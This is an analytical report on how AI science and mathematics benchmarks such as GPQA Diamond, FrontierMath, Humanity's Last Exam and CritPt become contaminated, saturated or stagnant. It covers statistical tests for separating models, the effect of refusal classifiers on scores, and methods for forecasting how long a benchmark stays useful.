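FrontierMath is largely private. Epoch AI has published 12 of the 338 problems and normally bases its reported scores on the rest. However, OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to a subset of it. OpenAI's models also compete on FrontierMath, so the company can study test problems that its rivals can't.

The problems that OpenAI can't see help check whether it trained its models on the ones it can, which would be the most serious kind of abuse. Models trained that way should do better on the problems OpenAI can see. The two groups may not be equally hard, so a gap alone isn't enough evidence, but an unusually large gap that appears only in OpenAI's models, and not in other developers', would be suspicious.

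This check can miss a small advantage. If the held-back group has 50 problems and a model solves half of them, the margin of error on that score is about 14 percentage points either way. Wholesale memorisation would probably show up, but a 5-point benefit would not.

Holding back some problems also can't show whether OpenAI used the visible ones to decide what its models should practise. Doing so would raise scores on both groups, because the held-back problems are of the same kind. OpenAI's access doesn't prove that it did this, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected Tiers 1–3 without such access.

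### When rankings survive

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt has studied how this kind of practice affects comparisons between models. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes his view that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that practising for a type of test is acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but becomes a problem when some models have practised more than others. On this view, inflated scores can still rank models correctly if all the models have had the same preparation.

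They tested this on 56 base models. Models from after November 2023 beat older ones trained with the same amount of computing power by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. They then gave every model the same extra training on similar questions, using about 100,000 multiple-choice examples for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to about half a point on both tests, too little to distinguish from chance.

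Two further experiments support the explanation that the newer models had practised more. When the researchers gave only some of the older models extra training, those models gained a similar lead over the rest. They also changed the format of two other tests, HellaSwag and ARC (a set of school science questions). Newer models had a large advantage when the questions were multiple choice, but none when they had to judge how likely each answer was as a continuation of the question. If the newer models had memorised the answers, they should have led in both formats.

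Giving every model equal practice works well when the models' weights are public, but buyers and outside evaluators can rarely do it with the leading commercial models, which they most want to compare. An easier check is to alter familiar tasks slightly. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* altered 89 programming tasks in this way, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. But without also testing a model that wasn't trained on the originals, nobody can tell how much of the drop came from the altered tasks being harder.

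Memorising questions, like practice, seems to have little effect on how models rank. Xiao and Cheng ranked 47 public models on original and reworded questions. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. If contamination raises every model's score by a similar amount, the order stays the same. In a simulation where half of the models had an advantage on half of the questions, the order didn't change noticeably until the advantage reached about 16 points.

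These were mostly older models of widely varying ability, so the high correlation is weak evidence about how today's closely matched top models rank. Exposure can also be very uneven. ERNIE, for example, reproduced a third of GPQA's main set from memory. One of the models deliberately trained on GSM8K's test questions fell 17 places when Xiao and Cheng ranked it on reworded questions instead.

### How much of the rise contamination can explain

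Web searches can explain very little of the rise in scores on Humanity's Last Exam, because scores without tools rose by more than 30 points. Han and colleagues report that Grok 4 and GPT-5 both scored about 25% without tools in August 2025. Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools the following year.

Exposure in training is harder to rule out, because nobody outside the companies can inspect the data. When researchers reworded MMLU questions, scores fell by an average of 7 points. That may overstate the effect of exposure, since rewording can make questions harder. As a rough guide, suppose exposure adds 7 points to a newer model's score and nothing to an older one's. It would then account for less than a quarter of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam, but about 40% of the gain on GPQA Diamond, where scores rose from 77.3% for o1 to 94.5% for Mythos Preview. Contamination could therefore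 account for a large share of recent gains on an old public benchmark whose scores have little room left to rise.

The best evidence that most of the progress is real comes from questions that the models could not have seen. The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad took place after Mythos Preview's training cutoff. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview scored 97.6% on it, compared with 42.3% for Opus 4.6. Two of the three models that graded the proofs were Anthropic's, but the third, from Google, found no fault in 58 of the 60 solutions. The official answers to CritPt, a physics benchmark, are private, and scores on it rose from under 6% for GPT-5 to 32.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

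Contamination probably adds a few points to most frontier models' science scores, and considerably more for some models and some older public benchmarks. It can't explain most of the rise in scores. Practice on similar questions may explain a larger share, but no one has measured its effect on the leading commercial models. Even if none of the questions leaked, a model will therefore probably do somewhat worse on unfamiliar kinds of scientific problem than its benchmark scores suggest.

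## Testing whether a benchmark has saturated

Leading models' scores can bunch together because the models have correctly answered nearly every question whose reference answer is right, because they all fail the same hard questions, or because wrong reference answers lower all their scores by the same amount. The leaderboard looks much the same in each case. Differences in how testers run the models can also change scores by several points, so those need checking first.

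### Refusals

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that screen each prompt for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering topics. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that a flagged prompt never reaches the model. In Anthropic's apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Testers using the API get a refusal, and can retry the question on Opus 4.8 or count it as a failure.

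*Claude Fable 5* (2026), by the testing company Vals AI, gives Fable 5 a GPQA Diamond score of 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused. When refusals counted as failures, the score was 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th.

The gap of 37.6 points consists of refused questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so neither figure is Fable 5's own accuracy. In Vals AI's archived GPQA Diamond results, Opus 4.8 scores 92.42% by itself. If it did equally well on the refused questions, they made up about 41% of the benchmark, and Fable 5 got about 94% of the others right. That estimate isn't comparable with other models' scores. The classifiers target biology and chemistry, so the questions Fable 5 answered probably include a larger share of physics than the full set.

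The two scoring rules distort a saturation test in opposite directions. With a fallback, part of Fable 5's score comes from Opus 4.8, which makes the two models look more alike than they are. Counting refusals as failures creates a gap of almost 40 points that has little to do with scientific ability. A tester who compared only a few leading models, including Fable 5, could conclude from that gap that GPQA Diamond was far from saturated.

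Refusals were still common in the next version. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that fallback models helped with 195 of 262 tasks on SRE Bench, and that counting those tasks as failures cut the score from 22.90% to 10.69%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, fallback models helped with only 23 of 267 tasks, and the same recount cut the score from 85.02% to 79.03%.

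Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for agents, separates the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone from those where Opus 4.8 stepped in. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the first group, compared with 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. Testers can do the same on a science benchmark by publishing the share of questions refused and every model's accuracy on the questions that none of them refused. A buyer who needs help with biology should also see the score with refusals counted as failures, because it is closer to what the buyer will get.

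Some leading models may be missing from a leaderboard. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic required users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, which would have exposed the private questions. Leaving out one of the strongest models can make the field look more tightly bunched than it is.

### Effort, tools, prompts and graders

Evaluators can run even a multiple-choice test in different ways. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four popular programs for running GPQA Diamond and finds that they use different instructions and default temperatures (the temperature controls how random a model's output is). Epoch AI ran OpenAI's gpt-oss under several combinations and got average scores between 74% and 80%. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so chance could explain that whole range, and scores varied about as much when the settings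 stayed the same.

The company that hosts an open model can affect its score more than the prompt does. Some hosts cut responses short or returned nothing. Amazon Bedrock never received the reasoning-effort setting that Epoch AI sent through an intermediary, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels. A tester who missed this might have concluded that extra reasoning no longer improved scores on GPQA Diamond. On agent benchmarks, the software that gives the model its tools has a larger effect. Switching it changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, by up to 11%.

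Testers should also count each model only once. On Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page, the top two entries are both GPT-6 Astra, at 96.3% and 96.1%. The higher-effort setting has the lower score, so the difference is probably noise. Epoch AI uses each model's highest score across settings in its capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. This is reasonable for estimating what a model can do, but it also lets lucky runs raise the score. Under that rule, gpt-oss would get 80%.

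Tools and graders need the same check. Artificial Analysis gives models a code tool on CritPt v2, a revised version of the physics benchmark, so those scores shouldn't be compared with scores from runs without tools. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed its grading of SciCode, a test of scientific programming, so that slow but correct code would no longer count as a failure. A grading fault that affects every model can keep all of them below the same score and look like a limit on their ability.

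A saturation test should use scores from a single tester, though mixing developers' own scores with independent ones matters less when the differences between models are large. Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores for eight models with its own runs and found no statistically significant difference, but its standard errors were 2 to 3 points, so it could easily have missed a small bias. Six of the seven scores that came from developers were higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across the seven was about 1 point. That could be luck, but a bias of that size would matter in Vals AI's results, where only 1.5 points separate the first model from the fifth.

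### The saturation index

The index that Akhtar and colleagues developed measures how closely the top five models bunch together, compared with the uncertainty in their scores.

Let s₁ be the best model's score and s₅ the fifth-best, both as fractions between 0 and 1. The standard error of a score s, which measures how far chance typically moves it, is:

SE(s) = √(s(1 − s) / m)

For a simple random sample, m would be n, the number of questions. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of n instead, so that the result depends less on the benchmark's size. The standard error of the gap between the two models combines both uncertainties:

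SE(gap) = √(s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m)

Dividing the gap by its standard error gives R, and the index S follows from it:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE(gap)

S = exp(−R²)

S is 1 when the first and fifth models have the same score, and it falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation very high from 0.9, high from 0.7 to 0.9, moderate from 0.3 to 0.7, low from 0.01 to 0.3, and very low below 0.01.

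Suppose the best model scores 96.3% on a benchmark with 198 questions and the fifth scores 94.5%, a gap of 1.8 points. Using the square root of 198, about 14, as the sample size gives the gap a standard error of 7.9 points. R is then 0.23 and S is 0.95, which is very high saturation. With all 198 questions, the standard error is only 2.1 points, R is 0.86 and S is 0.48, which is moderate. In Vals AI's actual results for GPQA Diamond, the top five models range from 95.45% to 93.94%, a gap of three questions. S is 0.97 with the reduced sample size and 0.64 with the full one.

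The full sample size describes chance variation much better. Epoch AI puts the standard error of GPT-5's score on GPQA Diamond at 2.2 points. The formula gives 2.6 points with 198 questions and 9.6 with the reduced number. But putting the full number into the index makes its labels misleading, as five of the paper's own examples show. The last column here is recalculated from the published gaps and errors:

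| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, first to fifth | S, reduced sample | S, full sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | below 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | below 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | below 0.01 |

The top five models on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, all score between 98.2% and 99.2%. Few people would deny that the benchmark is saturated, but its saturation is low on the full-sample index. One reason is that equally good models rarely get identical scores. If chance affects five equal models independently, the gap between the best and the worst averages about 1.6 standard errors, and S at that gap is only 0.07.

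The reduced sample size causes the opposite problem when the same paper tests whether the top models are statistically alike. The test counts them as alike if the gap between their scores is smaller than 1.96 standard errors. On Humanity's Last Exam, that limit is 18 points, so the models count as alike despite a gap of 11.4 points. Akhtar and colleagues nevertheless describe this benchmark as strongly discriminative, and they are surely right, because the limit is less than 3 points when the formula uses all 2,500 questions.

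S is therefore useful for ranking benchmarks by how tightly their top scores cluster, as long as everyone uses the same sample-size rule. Its value for a single benchmark depends too much on that rule to be a good basis for deciding when to retire the benchmark.

### Comparing models question by question

A tester with the individual answers can do better than either version of the formula. Both versions treat the two models' scores as if they came from separate sets of questions, but the models answer the same questions. Those that both models get right or both get wrong provide no evidence about which is better.

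Suppose model A gets 190 of 198 questions right and model B gets 186. Both miss six questions, B misses another six that A solves, and A misses two that B solves. If the models were equally good, each of those eight disagreements would be like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as six to two would occur about 29% of the time, so this is weak evidence that A is better. For a split of six to zero, the figure would be 3%, below the usual threshold of 5%. For five to zero, it would be 6%.

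One model therefore has to beat another on at least six questions to show a significant difference, however large the benchmark is. Running each model many times measures its performance on the benchmark's questions more precisely, but it doesn't show how well the model would do on other questions of the same kind, which is what most readers want to know.

*A benchmark is a sensor* estimates how much precision a benchmark loses near the top of its scale, using a simple model based on Epoch AI's capability index. In the model, a benchmark score follows an S-shaped curve as capability rises, steep in the middle and flat at both ends. A score of 50% on FrontierMath's hardest tier measures an AI system's capability to within about 0.75 index points either way, but at 95% the uncertainty is 4 points.

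That increase is probably too large, because the calculation assumes that scores are equally noisy across the scale. The post acknowledges that they usually vary less near the ends. If the noise shrinks there as in the standard-error formula, the uncertainty at 95% would be about 1.7 points, still more than twice the uncertainty in the middle of the scale.

### What 60 benchmarks show

Akhtar and colleagues applied their index to 60 text-only benchmarks, most of which appeared in at least five developers' reports. Twenty-three researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, authors, answer format and other properties, and a second person reviewed every entry. Saturation was high or very high on 29 of the benchmarks, including 14 where it was very high.

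Saturation was more common among older benchmarks. Of those released within the previous 24 months, 42.9% had high or very high saturation, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. The average index was 0.51 for the newer group and 0.60 for the older one.

This is weak evidence that age causes saturation, because the trend wasn't statistically significant. Even with 20 benchmarks in each age group, the difference of 11.6 points would have a margin of error of about 31 points. The study also assessed each benchmark only once, so it shows which ones had saturated by then but not how fast, although most of its hypotheses concern speed. Tracking the same benchmarks over several years would measure speed much better.

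The choice of benchmarks may have hidden part of the effect. Developers tend to stop reporting tests that no longer make their new models look good, and the study was less likely to include benchmarks that few developers report, so some old, saturated benchmarks may be missing. Other old benchmarks may have leaderboards that nobody updates, which leaves their top scores further apart than current models' scores would be.

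**Private questions.** In their conference slides, Akhtar and colleagues present the similar saturation of public and private benchmarks as disproving a myth, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private (the paper also gives the number as eight). If the index typically varies by 0.35 between benchmarks, then with four private benchmarks the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.35 either way, or a third of the scale. Keeping questions private could therefore delay saturation considerably without this study detecting it. A sponsor still has good reason to doubt that privacy is enough, since models can improve at a subject without seeing the test.

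**Answer format.** The comparison between closed-ended and open-ended benchmarks is more balanced, with groups of 28 and 31 benchmarks of similar ages, and it shows no meaningful difference. The hope of a longer useful life is therefore not enough reason for a sponsor to pay for open-ended grading, although open-ended questions may test something that closed-ended ones can't.

The study found that expert-curated benchmarks resisted saturation better than crowdsourced ones of comparable age. This is its most relevant result for someone deciding whether to hire specialists, but the crowdsourced benchmarks were generally much older, which makes the two groups hard to compare. The "expert" label is also broad. It covers GPQA, the thoroughly saturated MATH-500, and ARC-AGI, which is one of the paper's main examples of a durable expert benchmark even though its abstract puzzles require no scientific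 training. Experts may just write harder questions, and the study can't show whether equally hard questions from another source would last as long.

Larger benchmarks were less saturated. Some of this difference is real, because more questions make it easier to tell two models apart. But the number of questions is also part of the formula for the index, S, so S falls as a benchmark grows even if the scores stay the same. With scores of 96.3% and 94.5%, S is 0.95 for 198 questions and 0.69 for 10,000. A study that used only the gap in scores could show whether large benchmarks are less saturated for any other reason.

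In a joint analysis of these properties, age and size had the most consistent effects. The statistical model explained about 88% of the variation in the index. That is a very close fit for 60 benchmarks and nine kinds of explanatory factor, so the model may have fitted some of the noise in this sample. Testing it on new benchmarks would show how well it predicts.

### A high index below the ceiling

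A more basic limitation is that the index measures only whether the top models can be told apart, while saturation also requires scores near the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the top model always counts as having reached it. LiveBench, a general test with regularly updated questions, gets an index of 0.99 although its best models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues recognise this as probable stagnation, but readers couldn't tell that from the index alone.

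A benchmark that no model can solve can have as high a saturation index as a saturated one. On CritPt, o4-mini averaged 0.6% and Claude Opus 4 averaged 0.3%. If those had been the first and fifth scores, the index would have been 0.99.

A tester relying on the index would have judged GPQA Diamond highly saturated while it could still register progress. The paper lists five leading scores from 87.7% down to 82.9%. It gives the number of questions as 564 instead of 198, but the index is high with either number (0.80 or 0.88). Yet the best score in Vals AI's later results is almost 8 points higher than the best on that list.

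Stagnation, where models bunch together below a benchmark's ceiling, can end when a new kind of model arrives. Akhtar and colleagues' slides give the first version of ARC-AGI as an example. A sponsor who had retired it during the plateau would have missed the change.

### When a faulty test looks like stagnation

Wrong reference answers can also hold scores down, which is easy to mistake for a limit on the models. Epoch AI made this mistake with FrontierMath. At one point, models had collectively solved 57% of the problems. Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%, cautiously assumed the true figure was 10%, and inferred that about 20% of the problems were probably out of reach for current models.

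Epoch AI later corrected or removed 42% of the problems, so the models had already solved about as many problems as the original benchmark had sound ones. Much of the benchmark's apparent mathematical difficulty probably came from faulty problems.

When the top scores on a benchmark level off below 100%, a tester can have specialists check the failed questions to see whether the models or the questions are at fault. Suppose the five best models all score between 70% and 72% on a benchmark with 200 questions. The top model fails 56 questions, and specialists find that 48 of them have wrong reference answers or other faults that caused its answers to be marked wrong. If the 144 questions it passed are sound, the benchmark has 152 sound questions, which puts the ceiling at 76%. The model has solved 95% of the sound questions, so the benchmark is nearly saturated even though the best score is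 72%.

If the specialists find faults in only six of the 56 questions, the ceiling is 97% and the model has failed 50 valid questions, so the benchmark has stagnated. The leaderboard is the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only the scores can distinguish them.

The specialists can start by checking questions where several models give the same answer and it differs from the reference answer. If the models give different wrong answers to the same question, the question may be very hard or missing information. If each model fails different questions, at least one model can answer each of those questions. Running the models several times will then show whether each one consistently fails the same questions or its results just vary between runs.

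### Reaching a verdict

A tester should first rerun the leading models under the same conditions, including each model only once and keeping a separate count of refusals and technical failures. The tester should then compare the models question by question. If one clearly beats another, the benchmark can still distinguish between them, whatever its saturation index.

If the benchmark can't separate the models, the tester needs a specialist audit to estimate the ceiling. The number of questions between the best score and the ceiling then shows whether the benchmark has room left. If that gap is fewer than six questions, even a model that answered every sound question correctly could not show a statistically significant improvement over the current leader. The gap needs to be larger if the next model is expected to miss a few questions that the leader gets right.

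| Can the top models be separated? | What the audit finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Not needed for this decision | Still useful for comparing them |
| No | Fewer than six sound questions left to win | Saturated |
| No | Many sound questions that the models answer wrongly | Stagnated |
| No | Many faulty questions or grading errors among the failures | Faulty test, to repair and run again |

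A benchmark can be both faulty and saturated, as in the example with a ceiling of 76%. Repairing the questions and retesting the models will show whether their scores differ on the corrected version.

On GPQA Diamond, the best score in Vals AI's results is equivalent to 189 correct answers out of 198. If the ceiling is about 97%, as the experts' rate of agreement suggests, only three more correct answers are possible and the benchmark is saturated. If every reference answer is right, nine more are possible, and the benchmark could still show that a perfect model is better than the current leader. Vals AI and Artificial Analysis had both stopped using the benchmark for new comparisons by September 2026, and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) had called it clearly saturated in May. That is probably right, but specialists could settle the matter by auditing the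 nine remaining questions, which would take a few days of their time.

A benchmark may also saturate in some subjects before others. On GPQA Diamond, o1 was near the ceiling in physics but still failed many chemistry questions, a difference that the overall score doesn't show. Scores for individual subjects are less precise because they are based on fewer questions. If two models each score about 90% on a subject with 66 questions, the margin of error on the difference is about 10 points. A sponsor who wants to know when each subject saturates has to commission enough questions in each from the start.

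## How long expert-written benchmarks have lasted

GPQA Diamond distinguished between leading models for about two years. The hardest tier of FrontierMath lasted little more than a year. The best models still scored about 65% on Humanity's Last Exam after 20 months.

| Benchmark | Released | First leading score | Reached 50% | Reached 90% | Latest leading score | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
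| GPQA Diamond, no tools | November 2023 | 39% (GPT-4) | May 2024 (GPT-4o) | November 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 96.3% (GPT-6 Astra, xhigh effort) | 24 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | January 2025 | 8.3% (o1) | April 2026 (Claude Mythos Preview) | Not yet | 56.8% (Claude Mythos Preview) | 15 so far |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | January 2025 | – | By February 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6) | Not yet | 65.0% (Claude Fable 5.1, best effort setting) | 20 so far |
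| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, with code | November 2024 | Under 2% | March 2026 (GPT-5.4 Pro, v1) | By September 2026 (v2) | 94% (v2) | 22 at most |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, with code | Mid-2025 | 13% (GPT-5 Pro, October 2025) | By June 2026 (v2) | September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra, v2) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, v2, best effort setting) | About 14 |
| CritPt, no tools | September 2025 | 5.7% (GPT-5) | Not yet | Not yet | 35.7% (Claude Fable 5.2, xhigh effort) | 14 so far |
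| FrontierScience short answers, no web access | December 2025 | 77.1% (GPT-5.2) | At release | – | 77.1% (GPT-5.2) | – |

The last column shows the months from a benchmark's release until a model scored 90%, or until the latest score if no model has reached 90%. For FrontierMath, v1 is the original version and v2 is the corrected one from June 2026.

The newest models are mostly missing from this record. Vals AI retired GPQA Diamond before GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 came out. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* now labels the original versions of Humanity's Last Exam and CritPt as legacy tests. FrontierScience scores stopped appearing sooner. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for that model, reports dozens of scores but none on FrontierScience, which the company built.

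### What moved each curve

Scores on **GPQA Diamond** rose fastest with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first of these in September 2024. In Vals AI's runs, the best score rose 9 points between GPT-4o in May 2024 (50.3%) and an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet that October (59.3%). It rose about 14 more points in the next two months, when o1 scored 73.2%.

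Greg Burnham of Epoch AI points out that GPQA outlasted some mathematics benchmarks, which saturated as soon as o1 came out. OpenAI's o3 scored 84.1% on GPQA in April 2025, Grok 4 reached 88.1% in July, and Gemini 3 Pro passed 90% in November. Burnham dates saturation to that winter, two years after GPQA's release. The top score has barely moved since February 2026, when Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 95.5%. Artificial Analysis reports 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra, an improvement of less than two questions.

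The date for 50% is approximate. GPT-4o's average score was half a question above 50%, so chance could easily have moved the date by a few months.

Scores on **Humanity's Last Exam** started low partly because its organisers had removed every question that leading models could answer. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reports that the best score at launch was 8.3%, by o1. GPT-5 scored about 25% without tools in August 2025. Overchat AI, a chatbot vendor, lists Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, at 37.5%. Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% in April 2026, almost 50 points above the best launch score 15 months earlier.

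Scores with tools have hardly risen since then. AI Stats, a site that collects developers' published results, lists Mythos Preview at 64.7% in April and Claude Fable 5 at 64.5% in June. In OpenAI's September comparison, Claude Fable 5.1 had the best score, 65.0%. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2%, slightly less than the 58.7% that AI Stats lists for GPT-5.4 Pro in March.

Wrong reference answers probably explain much of this plateau. Estimates of the error rate put the highest achievable score between 74% and 85%, so a model scoring 65% is closer to the maximum than it appears. Live Science reports that human experts score around 90% in their own fields, which is hard to reconcile with the organisers' finding that experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers.

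How long a benchmark lasts may also depend on the kind of questions it contains. To answer one question in Humanity's Last Exam, a model has to know who Jason's maternal great-grandfather was in Greek myth, which it can't work out by reasoning for longer. GPT-6 Astra scores about 10 points higher than Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath Tier 4 but about 8 points lower on Humanity's Last Exam. This may be because the exam depends more on specialised knowledge, although the two companies' models may also have used different search tools.

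FrontierMath lets models run Python, so its scores measure mathematical ability with computational help (Our World in Data). On Tiers 1–3, the best single run had reached 29% by October 2025. OpenAI reported 40.3% for GPT-5.2 Thinking that December (SiliconANGLE, 2025), and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 50% in March 2026. Claude Fable 5 set the next leading score in June, with 87% on the corrected version of the benchmark.

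GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 Tier 4 problems, or 13%, in October 2025 (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*). GPT-5.2 Pro, released in December, scored 31%, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38%. On the corrected version, The Decoder reports about 75% for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, and 88% for Fable 5. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September, more than 20 points above GPT-5.5, which was released five months earlier. Most of the Tier 4 scores in OpenAI's table fit a set of 41 problems, on which 97.6% would mean failing one problem.

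At first, the gains came largely from models becoming more reliable. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 problems. Earlier models had already solved 11 of them at least once, so only four were new.

OpenAI's access to many of the problems doesn't seem to explain the rise. The company has 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions, and Epoch AI holds back the other 20. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of the problems OpenAI had and 50% of the held-back ones, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% and 55%. Training on the problems OpenAI had should have produced the opposite pattern. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the held-back ones, but so few were held back that the gap could be due to chance.

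**CritPt** appears to have lasted best. The leading score on the original version was 5.7% at release and 11.6% at the start of 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, raised it to 32.3%. The latest leading score in Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* is 35.7%, and Claude Fable 5.2 holds the top three places at different effort settings.

This slow climb probably reflects problems with the answers and grading more than the difficulty of the physics. Models scored in the high 80s on the corrected versions. If those versions are right, CritPt went from almost unsolved to nearly saturated in about a year. Artificial Analysis now includes only the 40 hardest of the revised CritPt's 70 problems in its main index, which suggests that the other 30 no longer separate leading models well.

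### Forecasts and outcomes

Humanity's Last Exam said on its release that models could plausibly exceed 50% by the end of 2025. Without tools, models had reached about 38% by then, and they passed 50% just over three months after the deadline. With tools, they passed 50% by February 2026 at the latest, when Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53.1%, and possibly before the deadline. The forecast was very good, given that the best score was 8.3% when it was made.

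Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (October 2025) examined which problems existing models could solve given enough attempts. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 32 times on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3. A single run solved 29%, and the share solved at least once rose to 35% after two runs, 39% after four and 46% after all 32.

Each time the number of runs doubled, the gain was smaller, falling from 5.4 points to 1.5. If that pattern continued, GPT-5 would never get past about 50%. As a check, the researchers gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and it solved none of them.

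Adding other models' runs brought the total to 57%, and allowing for further runs gave the 70% limit mentioned earlier. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other model had, probably because it could search the web. The post also cited Epoch AI's projection that a single model would score 70% in the first half of 2026.

The projected date was right, but only because the benchmark was corrected. Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected version in June 2026. Faulty problems may have made 70% unreachable on the original version.

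The share of problems that any model had ever solved was a useful guide to scores over the next few months. On Tiers 1–3, it was 57% five months before a single run reached 50%. On Tier 4, it was 27% before GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31%, and 35% before GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38%. These are only three cases, and this method would have missed Tier 4's jump to 98% six months later. But a sponsor who has kept the results of old runs can calculate this share for free.

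The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) and found that almost all had been too cautious. Todd was more optimistic than most, but he had predicted only 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September (probably on Tiers 1–3, since the Tier 4 record was higher). His forecast was too low even without the corrections to the benchmark, because GPT-5.2 Thinking had passed 32% on the original version a year before the deadline.

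### Estimating how long a new benchmark will last

A sponsor can roughly forecast how long a new benchmark will last from how quickly models are improving in general and how sharply scores on the benchmark rise as they improve. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, measures general improvement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on it and GPT-5 scores 150.

As Epoch AI explains it, the method assigns each model a capability value, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. A statistical program then estimates the values that best reproduce the known scores. An early version covered about 40 benchmarks and 200 models, including many that had never been tested on the same benchmark.

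The model assumes that scores follow an S-shaped logistic curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both in index points, and a is the slope. A model scores 50% when C equals D, and a larger a makes scores rise more steeply around that point.

Rearranging the formula gives a straight line:

ln(score / (1 − score)) = a(C − D)

The left side, known as the log-odds, is −2.20 at a score of 10% and 2.20 at 90%. Going from 10% to 90% therefore requires a gain of 4.39 / a index points. Epoch AI found that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, with an illustrative slope of a = 0.3, the required gain is 14.6 points, which takes about 12.5 months.

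The slopes of real benchmarks seem to be gentler than that. The next table estimates them by pairing models' benchmark scores with their positions on the index:

| Benchmark | Models compared | Rise in index | Rise in score | Slope | Months from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro | 24.3 points | 50.3% → 91.7% | 0.11 | 33 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | o1, Gemini 3 Pro | 10.4 points | 8.3% → 37.5% | 0.18 | 21 |
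| FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1) | GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.4 Pro | 8.3 points | 12.5% → 37.5% | 0.17 | 22 |
| CritPt, original | GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.1 points | 5.7% → 32.3% | 0.19 | 20 |

A model that guesses on GPQA scores 25%, so the calculation treats 25% as zero. The climb from "10% to 90%" therefore runs from 32.5% to 92.5% in raw scores. Each slope is a rough estimate because it uses only two models. The index also draws on some of these benchmarks, which makes the fit look a little better than it should.

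The sponsor of a new benchmark can run a pilot to estimate how quickly scores will rise. Suppose a model at 150 on the index scores 20% on 100 trial questions and a model at 158 scores 45%. Their log-odds are −1.39 and −0.20, a difference of 1.19 over 8 index points, which gives a slope of 0.15. For the best model's score to rise from 45% to 80%, its log-odds have to increase by another 1.59, which at this slope takes 10.7 index points, or about nine months.

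With only 100 questions, though, the true slope could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.23, so the nine months could be as few as six or as many as 20. Testing more models across a wider span of the index would narrow these ranges more cheaply than writing more questions.

Models also improve while a benchmark is being written, which shortens its useful life after release. CritPt took about nine months to build, and the best models gain 10.5 index points in that time. If they could solve 10% of the planned questions when work began, then with a logistic slope of 0.18 per index point they would solve about 42% by release, leaving the sponsor with a benchmark that has much less room to measure further progress.

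### What breaks the estimate

Two of the slopes in the table can be checked against later results. Both would have led to bad forecasts, one too slow and the other too fast.

GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on Tier 4 in March 2026. Projecting from that score, the Tier 4 slope put a model at 90% about 13 months later, in April 2027. GPT-6 Astra reached 90% seven months before that date. On CritPt, the slope implies a score of about 84% for Claude Fable 5.2, but it scored 35.7%.

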